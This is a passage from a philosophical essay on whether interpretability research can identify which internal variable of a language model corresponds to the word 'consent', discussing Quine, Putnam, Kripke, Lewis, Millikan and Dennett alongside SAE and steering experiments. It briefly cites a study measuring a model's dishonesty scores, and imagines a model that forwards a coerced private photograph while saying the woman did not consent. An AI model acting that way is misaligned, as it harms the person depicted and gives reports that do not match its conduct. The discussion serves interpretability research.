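Those explanations disagreed about where the computation happens and what its intermediate variables are. Self-repair is mainly relevant to the location. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that a change in behaviour after removing a circuit establishes an effect of the removal, but "not yet a unique localisation".

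Two attention heads carry the same variable only if their readings match on every text, apart from a difference in scale, as with the three neurons in the imaginary layer. Similarly, a hospital that keeps copies of a signed consent form in two offices has one record in two places. If the patient withdraws her consent and only one office updates its copy, the hospital has two records that disagree.

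The main and backup heads in GPT-2 look more like duplicates. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names on other prompts, and that they start copying them on this task when researchers give them the activation the main heads normally receive. Both groups seem to carry the same information, the name to copy, though nobody has shown that they would match on every prompt.

Partial repair is harder to interpret. A backup that restores 70% of the lost score on average could restore 70% on every text, which would mean it carries the same variable on a smaller scale. It could also restore all of the lost score on 70% of texts and none on the rest, which would mean it depends on something else as well and so carries a different variable. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies between prompts, which is a reason to examine it text by text, although normalisation and suppression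 could also produce this variation.

A researcher can compare a dormant backup with the main component only by intervening, because the backup gives no useful reading while the main component is working. Suppose the main component tracks free agreement, its backup tracks any agreement, and two of her 100 test passages describe someone agreeing under threat. When she removes the main component, the model's answers change only on those two passages. She could report that 98% of the behaviour survived, but only the two changed answers show that the backup carries a different variable. She therefore needs many unusual cases, including threats, misunderstandings and withdrawn consent.

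Two copies might also assign the same value to every text but influence different behaviour. One could affect the model's answers to legal questions, and the other its decisions about sharing a private photograph. Their matching values would still make them one variable in one sense, but a researcher would have to remove both to stop the model from using it.

If two candidates differ only in borderline cases, such as that of the employee whose boss made the request, experiments can confirm that they differ without showing which one matches the word "consent".

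## Philosophical arguments that nothing fixes the match between word and variable

Some philosophers have argued that this difficulty affects every word, including "rabbit" and "plus", because no fact makes one interpretation of a speaker correct. They were writing about people, decades before language models. A researcher studying a model can rerun the same text as often as she likes, read every number the model computes and change any of them. This access weakens some of the arguments more than others.

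### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist learns to recognise "yes" and "no", and then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations. If people say yes in exactly the situations where an English speaker would say yes to "Rabbit?", Quine accepts that she has translated the whole sentence. But she may not have translated the word, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and "gavagai" could apply to those. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

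The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer is yes, which seems to suggest that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit. But her question relies on her translation of "same", which is also uncertain, so the answer doesn't settle what "gavagai" means.

| "Gavagai" translated as | "Same" translated as | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
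| Rabbit | Identical to | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | Belonging to the same animal as | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | Identical to | No |

The first two combinations fit the answer. The third takes one translation from each and does not fit. This illustrates Bostrom's point in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that each translation manual works on its own, but nobody can switch back and forth between them.

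Quine holds that a translator can extend such adjustments to the whole language. Two manuals could fit everything speakers say or would say and still give countless sentences different meanings. He never produced a complete pair, because that would take a second translation project as large as the first. The adjustments also quickly become awkward. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, but speakers will deny that it is a white gavagai, so the rival manual must translate "white" as "belonging to a white animal". A translator can plausibly always make further adjustments like this, but Quine doesn't prove it.

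In the lectures *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine applied the argument to his own language. One can say what "rabbit" refers to only in some background language, and the same question arises about that language's words. In practice, people stop asking at some point and take their own words at face value.

### When the speaker's internals are visible

Moore (1997), in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, explains that for Quine even a complete inventory of the physical facts leaves open which account of a word's reference is true. That inventory would include the facts about a speaker's brain, but Quine's story of the linguist concerns only what people say or are disposed to say. He deliberately set aside what happens inside the head because he was interested in the usage a community shares, not in how one speaker's brain works. A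 researcher looking for a variable inside a model is asking about its internal workings, so she has no reason to accept that restriction.

A model's internal structure could favour one translation manual over another. Quine knew that linguists prefer to pair short words with conspicuous wholes, but he regarded this as a translator's convention, not a law about speakers. In a model, researchers could test whether words for wholes and words for parts work differently. Suppose that a model uses one component for all its words for parts, such as "handle" and "slice", and that this component is inactive on "gavagai". This would count against translating "gavagai" as a word for rabbit parts, if a word for a part has to use that component. A defender of Quine could reject that assumption, but would then need another account of how the model uses the word.

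Moore also asks whether neurophysiological facts, or causal relations between words and things, could settle what behaviour leaves open. Taylor (2016) argues in *Quine on matters of fact* that Quine's arguments, even if we grant all their premises, establish something strictly weaker than the claim that there is no fact about translation.

The rabbit example also has less bearing on internal variables than one might expect, because rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are present in exactly the same situations. A single variable that is high whenever a rabbit is present therefore fits both translations. Similarly, "consent" could apply to people who consent or to the brief stages of their lives in which they do so, and the same variable would match either reading. Quine's argument leaves open how to describe what the variable is about. The candidates from the experiments pose a different problem,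 since they take different values on some texts.

Writers on AI sometimes confuse ordinary missing evidence with the problem Quine described. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares Quine's linguist to an image classifier that has learned to call snowy landscapes "wolf" because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. A picture of a wolf on grass would distinguish wolves from snowy landscapes, whereas no picture can distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts, so the classifier only lacks evidence and Quine's linguist has a different problem.

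PyPI's *gavagai*, a free software package named after the example, is meant to measure Quinean indeterminacy between two SAE dictionaries. It counts the one-to-one pairings in which all paired latents are similar enough, up to a maximum of 1,000, and converts the number of pairings *n* into the score

1 − 1/(1 + log *n*).

The score is 0 when only one pairing is possible. If each dictionary has ten pairs of near-duplicates, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to match them up, enough for the package's highest score, although swapping duplicates changes nothing of interest. Two dictionaries with no similar latents also get the highest score, even though they have no translation rather than too many. The package's description includes the caveat that the score depends on what one counts as similar, and it gives no results for real models.

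The separate and merged dictionaries in the earlier example are closer to Quine's manuals. Each reconstructs medical consent, *p* + *m*, without error. Combining the consent latent from one with the medical latent from the other gives 2*p* + *m*, which counts consent twice. But the two dictionaries differ in which latent is active on which text, so researchers can at least ask which dictionary better matches what later layers use.

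### Permuting what words refer to

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, began to develop a more general argument in *Realism and Reason* (1977). The version in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) needs very little technical detail. It can be illustrated with an imaginary world of only three people, in which Ben asked Ana for her consent and Ana consented. We can shift what every name refers to by one person, and reinterpret the other words to match.

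| Expression | Usual reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cara |
| "Cara" | Cara | Ana |
| "consented" | Ana | Ben |
| "asked" | Ben, who asked Ana | Cara, paired with Ben |

"Ana consented" is still true, because "Ana" now refers to Ben, and Ben is the one person "consented" applies to. "Cara consented" is still false, and "somebody consented" is still true. In general, if π is the shift, *a* the person a name refers to and *E* the set of things a predicate applies to, then

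*a* is in *E* exactly when π(*a*) is in π(*E*),

so no sentence changes its truth value. Three people can be rearranged in six ways, and four of these change whom "consented" applies to. Putnam also shows how to choose the rearrangement separately for each possible situation, so that every sentence remains true in the same situations as before. Knowing the truth value of every sentence in every situation would therefore not determine what any single word refers to.

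"Cat" might then refer to cherries. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* points out that Putnam did not believe this. He used it to argue that metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of objects that are independent of how anybody describes them, leads to absurdity.

One can rearrange the match between words and internal variables in the same way. Suppose a model has separate variables for consent and French. Somebody could pair the word "consent" with the French variable and reinterpret everything else a researcher says about the model so that it stays true. The researcher would object that raising the consent variable changes the model's output about consent, while raising the French variable changes the language of the output. Putnam's answer to such appeals is that "changes" and "causes" are words too, so a rearrangement can reinterpret them, along with any causal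 theory of reference added to settle the match.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses two things. What is supposed to constrain reference is the causal relation itself, and it does so whether or not anyone has a theory about it. That seems right. A wire connects a switch to one lamp and not to another, however perversely someone interprets the word "wire". (Lewis's own solution was that some classes are more natural than others, as van Fraassen (1997) describes in a paper of the same name.)

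Access to a model's internals greatly helps answer Putnam's more extreme rearrangements, because the occurrence of a word and the value of a variable are both events in the same computation, and a researcher can trace the connection between them. But several causal relations hold at once. The word "consent" raises the value of one variable, a second variable makes the model more likely to write "consent", and a third controls whether the model treats a patient as having agreed. Experiments can establish all three relations, but someone still has to decide which one makes a variable the word's counterpart.

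### A rule with an exception nobody has met

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. In it, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both rules. If she replies that she was following instructions about counting, the sceptic reinterprets "count" in a similar way.

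The same construction works for "consent". Let "consent*" mean consent, except that an agreement given through a brain implant always counts as consent*, even under threat. If none of a model's training texts mentions such agreements, every use of "consent" in those texts fits consent* as well.

With a model, the researcher can test the new case before it arises. She can write a passage in which a man agrees through an implant because somebody is threatening him, and see how the model processes it. She can't test every text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of only 20 tokens. But she can look for a separate pathway that handles implants, and if later layers use one variable for every kind of agreement, she has good reason to expect the model to treat untested cases the same way. In that sense she can discover which rule the model computes.

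Kripke's sceptic would accept all this. He never limited the evidence to behaviour, and claims that even an all-knowing observer of the speaker's mind would find no fact about which rule she meant. His main objection is that what a speaker would say can differ from what she ought to say, because speakers make mistakes. If the model answers that the threatened man consented, the word in its answer may mean consent, which makes the answer wrong, or consent*, which makes it right. Finding a special pathway for implants wouldn't settle which, since the pathway could be a defect.

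Kripke argues that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended it to do. The developers of a language model publish some of their intentions for it. But a rule like "respect people's consent" contains the word at issue, so the sceptic can ask whether the people who wrote it meant consent or consent*.

Quine's story of the linguist therefore depends heavily on the premise that only behaviour counts as evidence, while Kripke's argument does not need it. All the arguments do rely on the premise that any further fact, whether a gesture, a causal connection, an instruction or a circuit, must itself be interpreted. A researcher can do a good deal of useful work without answering that challenge. If she knows that the model will treat the threatened man as having consented, she can warn people who rely on it. The sceptic has given her no reason to doubt that prediction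 and has questioned only whether she is entitled to call the model's answer a mistake about consent.

### What charity rules out

Interpreters do have principles for choosing between translations. Quine would reject a translation manual on which people assert obvious contradictions. From the 1970s, Donald Davidson generalized this into a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should read speakers as holding beliefs that are mostly consistent and, in the interpreter's own view, mostly true, since someone who seems wrong about nearly everything has probably been misunderstood.

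In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a speaker, including internal ones, determine what the speaker believes, wants and means. His version of charity allows for understandable error, since the speaker should be interpreted as believing roughly what the interpreter would have believed after the same experiences. He also required that the meanings of sentences follow from reasonably simple rules.

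These constraints exclude some candidates for "consent". Suppose a model says that a patient who signs at gunpoint has not consented, and also that consent must be free. If we match the word with a variable for any agreement, forced or not, both statements are false. They are true if we match it with a variable for free agreement, so that match is more charitable. Simplicity counts against consent*, unless the model has a separate mechanism for implants.

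The constraints on interpretation don't exclude Putnam's rearrangements, which leave every true belief true. Davidson accepted this and concluded that reference is inscrutable. The principle of charity also doesn't settle the case of an employee who agrees because the request came from her boss, if the interpreter has no firm opinion about that case. Lewis was more optimistic. He was convinced that if all the known constraints allowed two radically different interpretations, somebody had overlooked a constraint, but he had no proof.

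Applying charity to a language model raises a further problem, because a model will write whatever a character would say. In a novel, it may have a villain say that a threatened person consented. The interpreter has to decide which outputs count as the model's own assertions before she can look for an interpretation that makes most of them true.

### Word meanings without basic parts

Holists about meaning think a single word is the wrong unit to match with a variable, since what a word means depends on its relations to all the other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the view that language models embody a kind of holism. The models place words with similar meanings near each other, and practitioners treat two models as agreeing on a word to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, the position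 of "consent" in a model matters only through its distance from "permission", "refusal" and other words.

Grindrod argues that even if an SAE reconstructs activations well, it doesn't follow that its latents are parts of a word's meaning. If an activation for "king" is a sum of latents for royalty, masculinity and leadership, that seems to suggest that the word's meaning might consist of those parts, with no need to mention other words. But one could also print each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could rebuild different words from the same pieces, even though the pieces would have nothing to do with meaning.

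Latents can be interpreted, so Grindrod also examines what they respond to. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one dictionary had four noticeably active latents. They responded to forms of "grow", to verbs ending in "-ing", to words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving parts of the body. The latent for "grow" reached 45% of its maximum activation, while the others reached 15% or less of theirs. It captures nearly the whole meaning of "growing", so it is hardly a basic part of that meaning. Large dictionaries can also contain more latents than the language has words, and absorption leaves them with categories such as women's names other than "Lily".

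Grindrod concludes that latents are further items in the same network of similarities as words, not the parts that make up word meanings. The items in this network must be separate, which is awkward because there is always a third direction between any two. He relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between the latents for salt and for air conditioning.

The argument removes an objection to holism but gives holism itself little support. It shows that SAE latents are poor candidates for basic meanings, but an SAE could produce such latents even if the model built its representations from basic parts. The number of items is also less fixed than the intuition suggests. Any one dictionary is finite, but the researcher chooses its size, which determines how many neighbours "consent" has.

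If holism is right, researchers should match whole patterns of relations. The variable for "consent" should be related to the variables for permission, refusal and coercion in the same way that the word "consent" is related to those words. This test is much more demanding than sorting a list of passages, and it would quickly rule out the French variable. It would be less useful for choosing between free agreement and any agreement, which have almost the same neighbours. Similarity also comes in degrees, so two variables can match the word about equally well.

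### Words in general and value words

If the arguments of Quine, Putnam and Kripke succeed, they apply to "rabbit", "cat" and "plus" as much as to "consent". Anyone willing to speak of a model's variable for French therefore can't reject a variable for consent on these grounds alone.

Quine allows that translations can diverge less when a sentence depends more directly on what speakers can see. People learn "bachelor" through other words, but its tie to "unmarried man" limits how it can be interpreted. "Momentum" has many ties, and physicists can give up any one of them and keep using the word. "Consent" looks more like "momentum". It has ties to freedom, understanding, age and the right to withdraw, and people who change their minds about one of these still seem to be talking about consent. Both words leave more room for rival interpretations than "rabbit" does, so this is not peculiar to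 value words.

The principle of charity gives a reason to doubt a unique match that applies especially to value words, because it tells the interpreter to rely on her own view of what is true. Interpreters agree about rabbits, but Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Alignment* that even people, with all the experience they share, may not have the same notion of love or democracy. Suppose a model says that a very drunk man who said yes did not consent, and that two variables inside it differ on exactly such cases. An interpreter who agrees with the model will match "consent" with the variable that is low for the drunk man, which makes the statement true. One who thinks he did consent may pick the other variable and conclude that the model made a mistake. Both have followed the principle of charity, which allows for a single false statement.

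People who disagree about whether the drunk man consented can't settle the matter by each giving "consent" a private meaning, because they think they disagree about the same thing. Astronomers could end their dispute over whether Pluto is a planet by voting on a definition, but a vote on the definition of "consent" would not settle whether anyone wronged the drunk man. An interpreter who uses her own answer to choose between the two variables is taking a side in that dispute.

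## Realist answers: what could make one candidate the right one

Two interpreters who disagree about the drunk man may match "consent" with different variables. A realist about the internal correlate holds that at most one of them is right, because one variable is the correlate regardless of which tools a researcher uses or what she wants to know. The realist then has to explain what makes that variable the correlate.

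*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the condition in the world that it represents. A researcher could prove that a model has three vehicles and still not know which of them, if any, represents consent.

Suppose a model has the three variables in this table.

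| Passage | Agreement was expressed | Agreement was free and informed | Text is about agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She understood the risks and told the surgeon to go ahead. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She signed the form because he threatened her. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She told the surgeon to stop. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The train was late. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can call them the expressed variable, the valid variable and the topic variable. Most English speakers would immediately pick the valid variable, since a patient who signs under threat hasn't consented. But they would be relying on their own grasp of the word, and the realist needs some fact that makes their choice correct.

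### What large networks reliably learn

One proposal starts from the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature, so all three candidates qualify, but so does "consent or cooking". They object that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that a mixture of the two does not. Another definition admits only properties that people can understand. This would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network represented before any chemist knew of it. It also makes features depend on people, which a realist can't accept.

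*Toy Models of Superposition* tentatively adopts the definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It calls this definition "slightly circular", presumably because a network counts as sufficiently large only when it has a neuron for every feature.

All three candidates would probably be useful to a large enough network. The topic variable helps to predict words like "form", the expressed variable helps to predict whether the surgeon picks up his scalpel, and the valid variable helps to predict whether the patient sues. The definition may rule out "consent or cooking", but it doesn't rule out any of the three. It might even add candidates, because a very large network has room for separate neurons for surgical consent and consent to cookies.

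### Convergence between models

The word "reliably" implies that separately trained networks end up with the same features. Under the test stated in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025), different architectures should converge if networks discover real patterns.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. To test this, they took pictures with captions, found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. If each item has ten neighbours, that means the two models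 share fewer than two of them on average. With a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

Later tests point in different directions. In 2025 Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of one text model into those of another without any matched examples to learn from, and the translations reached a cosine of up to 0.92 with the true vectors. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues reported that larger networks get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces disappeared, while some agreement about nearest neighbours remained. (Disagreement between SAEs that differ only in their seed is a separate matter, since both SAEs describe the same model.)

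Even perfect convergence wouldn't show which candidate is right. If two models placed all texts at exactly the same distances from one another, one space would be a shifted, rotated or reflected copy of the other. Any variable readable along a direction in one model would then be readable in the other, including all three candidates. This would show only that none of them is a quirk of a single model. Partial convergence is weaker evidence, because passages about free and coerced agreement have nearly the same neighbours, so two models could match on most neighbours while representing coercion differently. Large models also learn from much the same web text, so what they share may come from the text and not from the world.

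### Whether there is a variable to find

Anyone searching for the right variable assumes that the model has one. Under the strong feature hypothesis, it always does, because every intermediate result in a network is a direction, each direction stands for one concept that a person can understand by itself, and a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. There is good evidence that many concepts have directions, but it doesn't follow that everything a network computes has one.

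There may be no fixed stock of simple concepts. Consent could be simple, or it could consist of agreement, freedom and understanding. A researcher can't learn where to stop dividing just by finding more directions. Some variables also make sense only inside a computation, like the counter that a program uses to repeat a step ten times. A researcher who labelled such a variable by looking only at the passages on which it is high would miss what it does in the computation.

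The most serious objection to realism is that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without storing the rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may choose a move by searching thousands of continuations, without any component containing the reason for the choice. Similarly, a model might handle consent through hundreds of separate mechanisms, with different ones for signatures, threats at gunpoint and cookie banners. A probe could add up their effects into a "consent direction" even though the model had no single variable for consent.

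The best reply is that a realist about "consent" needs only one variable, not a complete list of them. The chess program has to store the move it has chosen, even if it doesn't store the reasons for it. A model could likewise compute a verdict about consent without storing its reasons, then store the verdict. This would be useful if many later steps need the verdict.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of sharing for other concepts. The researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, making the same change whatever the prompt asked. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the new concept determined the answer in 76, and in 101 when the replacement was twice as strong. Countries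 worked best and number words worst. So some concepts do have a variable that several later steps use, but experiments are needed to find out whether consent does too.

### Naturalness

David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things, while others are arbitrary collections. In his reply to Putnam a year later, he used this difference to explain how something outside the speaker's head helps fix reference. If several properties fit the way people use a word about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them, a view philosophers call reference magnetism. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and the longer another property's definition in those terms, the less natural it is.

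The rule easily excludes consent*, the notion under which agreement through a brain implant always counts. Consent* fits past use as well as consent does, but its definition needs an extra clause.

Lewis's proposal is less help with the three candidates. Poor fit rules out the topic variable, because people don't say that a patient consented every time the subject of consent comes up. Expressed agreement fits use less well than valid agreement, but its definition is shorter. Suppose expressed agreement fits 90 of every 100 things people say about consent, while valid agreement fits 98 but needs two additional conditions, freedom and understanding. Valid agreement wins only if the penalty for each additional condition is less than four points of fit. Lewis didn't say how large the penalty should be, and we can't get it from physics either, because a definition of either property in terms of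 mass and charge would be hopelessly long.

Counting how many directions a variable needs inside the model is one possible measure of naturalness, but it would not favor valid agreement or expressed agreement over an arbitrary blend of the two. If each has a direction, so does the blend, and all three are equally simple. No direction is simpler than any other, because an engineer can rotate the running total of activations without changing what the model does.

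Even if naturalness settled that the word "consent" refers to valid agreement, the realist would still need to explain what makes a variable in the model represent valid agreement.

### What training kept a variable for

Williams and colleagues ask, more generally, what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Ruth Millikan's answer, developed in the 1980s, is the state's history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped, so pumping is the heart's function. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), applies the idea to learning as well as evolution. On his account, roughly, selection or learning shapes a system to perform certain tasks, and an internal state represents the condition whose connection with that state explains how the system succeeds at them.

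Training gives a language model the right kind of history. It changes the weights to lower the prediction error, so it tends to keep variables that help to predict the text. On this view, the correlate of "consent" is the variable that training kept because it tracked consent.

That rules out the topic variable, which training kept because it predicts vocabulary. The expressed and valid variables are harder to separate. Suppose the training text has 1,000 passages in which somebody agrees, freely in 990 of them. The two variables have the same value on those 990, so they improve prediction equally there. Only the other ten can explain why training kept a variable that is low when somebody agrees under threat. Without those ten, the training history would fit both descriptions.

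Philosophers illustrate this problem with frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it, so the state that triggers its tongue could represent flies or small dark moving things. Millikan argues that it represents food, because only food helped the frog's ancestors survive. Others appeal to the same evolutionary history but argue that it represents what the frog's eye can detect.

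Developers can at least investigate a model's past in ways that biologists can't. They could train the model again without the ten coerced passages and see whether the valid variable still develops. Retraining a large model would be very expensive, but the result would be evidence about function that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of consent.

A variable may also have different functions at different stages of training. A model first learns to predict text and later learns how to behave, sometimes with the help of a document such as *Claude's Constitution*. Training could first keep a variable because it helps predict what characters in novels say, and later keep it because it helps the model decide how to respond to requests. The realist has to say which of these two functions makes a candidate the right one.

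### What the model's decisions depend on

One can also ignore the past and choose the variable that the model's decisions about consent now depend on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that such facts exist. They argue that a network that handles new texts must have learned regularities, so its internal computations contain an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the "ur-explanation", which interpretability researchers try to extract, and hold that it is unique.

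They also say what would count as success. Let *xᵢ* be the activation at layer *i*, and let *sᵢ* be what a proposed explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is faithful to the extent that *sᵢ* closely matches *xᵢ* at every layer, on the texts in question. So a researcher who claims that the model checks for threats before it reaches a verdict is wrong if the activations show no such step, even if she predicts every verdict correctly.

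This supports the realist's claim that what the model computes doesn't depend on who is studying it, but it doesn't pick out a unique set of variables. The separate and merged dictionaries in the earlier example both reproduce the activation *p* + *m* exactly at that layer, but only one has a latent that is active on all consent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that which explanation is best depends on the interpreter's concepts and on what she wants to do with it.

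They adopt three criteria from Harding (2023) for when an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task. The activation must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that if a researcher copies in the information from another text, the model should become more likely to wrongly treat the current text as having the property.

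All three candidates can meet the criteria, each for a different property. If the researcher raises the valid variable on the passage about the threat, the model may treat the signature as binding. If she raises the topic variable on the passage about the train, the model may start to write about forms. Meeting the criteria shows that each variable represents something, but the realist also has to specify which decisions matter to make one of them the correlate of "consent".

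Perhaps the decisions that matter are those that a rule like "respect people's consent" is meant to govern. Suppose a user asks the model to pass on a private photograph, and the conversation shows that the woman in it agreed only because her former partner threatened her. If the model passes it on but would have refused if she had said no, its decision depends on the variable for expressed consent. Choosing by causal role then means choosing the candidate that most speakers would reject.

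Williams and colleagues doubt there is one true way to divide a network, since a biologist can study organs, cells or molecules and none of these levels is the only real one. A realist can agree, because organs and cells are equally real and still only one organ is the heart. But organs contain cells, so the two descriptions are compatible, whereas the expressed and valid variables have opposite values for the same photograph.

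### What the model can report

If a model says that somebody consented, it must get the answer from somewhere, and a realist could say that the correlate is the variable it gets it from. The study with France and China offers a way of looking for such variables. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction along which a small change in the activation makes the model more likely to produce that token, at once or later in the text. The scores for all the tokens are

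*W J h*,

where *h* is the activation, *J* is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the activations at the last layer, and *W* turns those into a score for every token. The average runs over 1,000 texts, so a token scores highly if the model is generally ready to say it, not just about to say it now.

The researchers then tested whether reports depend on these directions in particular. They split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part that a few of the directions could rebuild and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but using it to swap one concept for another put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

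The result was similar for reasoning steps that a model does not write out. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first represent the concept "spider". Swapping the small part of such an intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the small part at its normal value.

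Other tasks don't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" along them. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It seems to have one representation of the language that it can report and reason with, and something else that keeps its own writing in Spanish. A model could similarly have one representation of consent that it uses to answer questions about consent correctly, while its routine decisions depend on something else.

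The directions for some value words causally affect a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reflect on ethical principles when asked. After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" scored higher even when the model wasn't asked to reflect, and its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

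None of these experiments concerns consent, and the paper doesn't offer a theory of what words refer to. Of the three candidates, its method would probably favour the topic variable. A model is disposed to output "consent" even when a patient refuses, because "she did not consent" also contains the word. The researchers note a related limit, which is that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are connected. Similarly, a list containing "consent" and "threat" wouldn't show whether the consent was valid. The list also isn't unique, because there are more tokens than dimensions, so one activation has many decompositions.

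The realist can reply that a report is an answer to a question rather than the use of a word. The correlate is then whatever determines whether the model answers yes or no to "Did she consent?". This rules out the variable that tracks whether consent is the topic, and in a model that has learned about threats, it favours the variable that tracks valid consent.

### When the grounds conflict

In a model that handled consent well, function, causal role and report could all identify the valid variable. Training would have kept that variable because it tracked free and informed agreement, and the model would use it both to answer questions and to decide what to do with a photograph. A researcher could check most of this, and the realist would have a strong case about that model.

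But a model might forward the photograph and, when asked, answer that the woman did not consent. Its action would then depend on the variable for expressed consent, and its answer on the variable for valid consent. The realist has to decide whether causal role or report matters more, and can't appeal to the researcher's interests, because the correlate is supposed to be the same whatever those interests are.

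Function seems the best criterion for picking out the correlate, because it leaves room for mistakes. If the correlate is whatever drives the decision, the model made no mistake about consent when it passed the photograph on, because it correctly applied a notion of consent under which the woman had agreed. If the correlate is instead the variable that training kept because it tracked consent, we can say what seems true, that the model represents her lack of consent and fails to act on it.

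On this ranking, a model's weights alone don't settle whether it contains a correlate of "consent". Suppose somebody filled a model with random weights that happened to match the trained model's exactly. Every experiment would give the same results on both. Yet the second model has no training history, so none of its variables has a function and nothing in it would be the correlate of "consent". A realist who wanted the answer to lie in the weights will find this hard to accept, though Millikan accepts the parallel conclusion about a creature that comes into existence by accident.

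Function also fails to single out one candidate when the training text does not distinguish between them. Suppose two variables are both low under threat and both high for a well-informed patient, and they differ only on the employee who agrees because the request came from her boss. If the training text contains no such employees, or describes them as consenting about half the time, both variables may have survived training for the same reason. The model's history then gives no reason to prefer either variable, and the realist needs some other basis for saying that one of them is the right one.

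## Deflationary answers: features as useful patterns

When two variables survived training for the same reason, a deflationist doesn't look for further grounds to choose between them. On a deflationary view, a researcher who says that a model has a variable for consent can be right or wrong, but whether she is right depends partly on what she chooses to predict or change, how finely she divides the cases, and how many mistakes she accepts.

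Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will continue a story with the surgeon picking up his scalpel. The variable for expressed agreement is useful for this, and she can call it the model's consent variable. A colleague who wants to predict whether the model will tell a threatened patient about her rights may need the variable for valid agreement. The deflationist thinks both researchers are right and that there is no further question about which variable is the correlate of "consent". Which variable they call the consent variable doesn't affect the activations, the weights or the outcome of any experiment.

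### Patterns in a noisy bar code

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a view of this kind about people's beliefs. He starts with a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars. The program then adds random noise. Dennett shows six frames with different amounts of noise. The bars are obvious in the cleanest frame, and nobody can see them in the noisiest.

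Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and then the exceptions usually takes fewer. Specifying the position of one dot takes about ten bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits plus the rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of their positions would be longer than the dot-by-dot version, but an efficient code for the errors needs only about 730 bits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing.

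For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars can therefore be real even if nobody notices them. The noisiest frame has no such shorter description, although the same program made it.

Two people can also use different patterns in the same data. Jones bets on the next dot using the simple rule about bars, and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder for each prediction. Both make money, and Dennett thinks neither pattern is an illusion.

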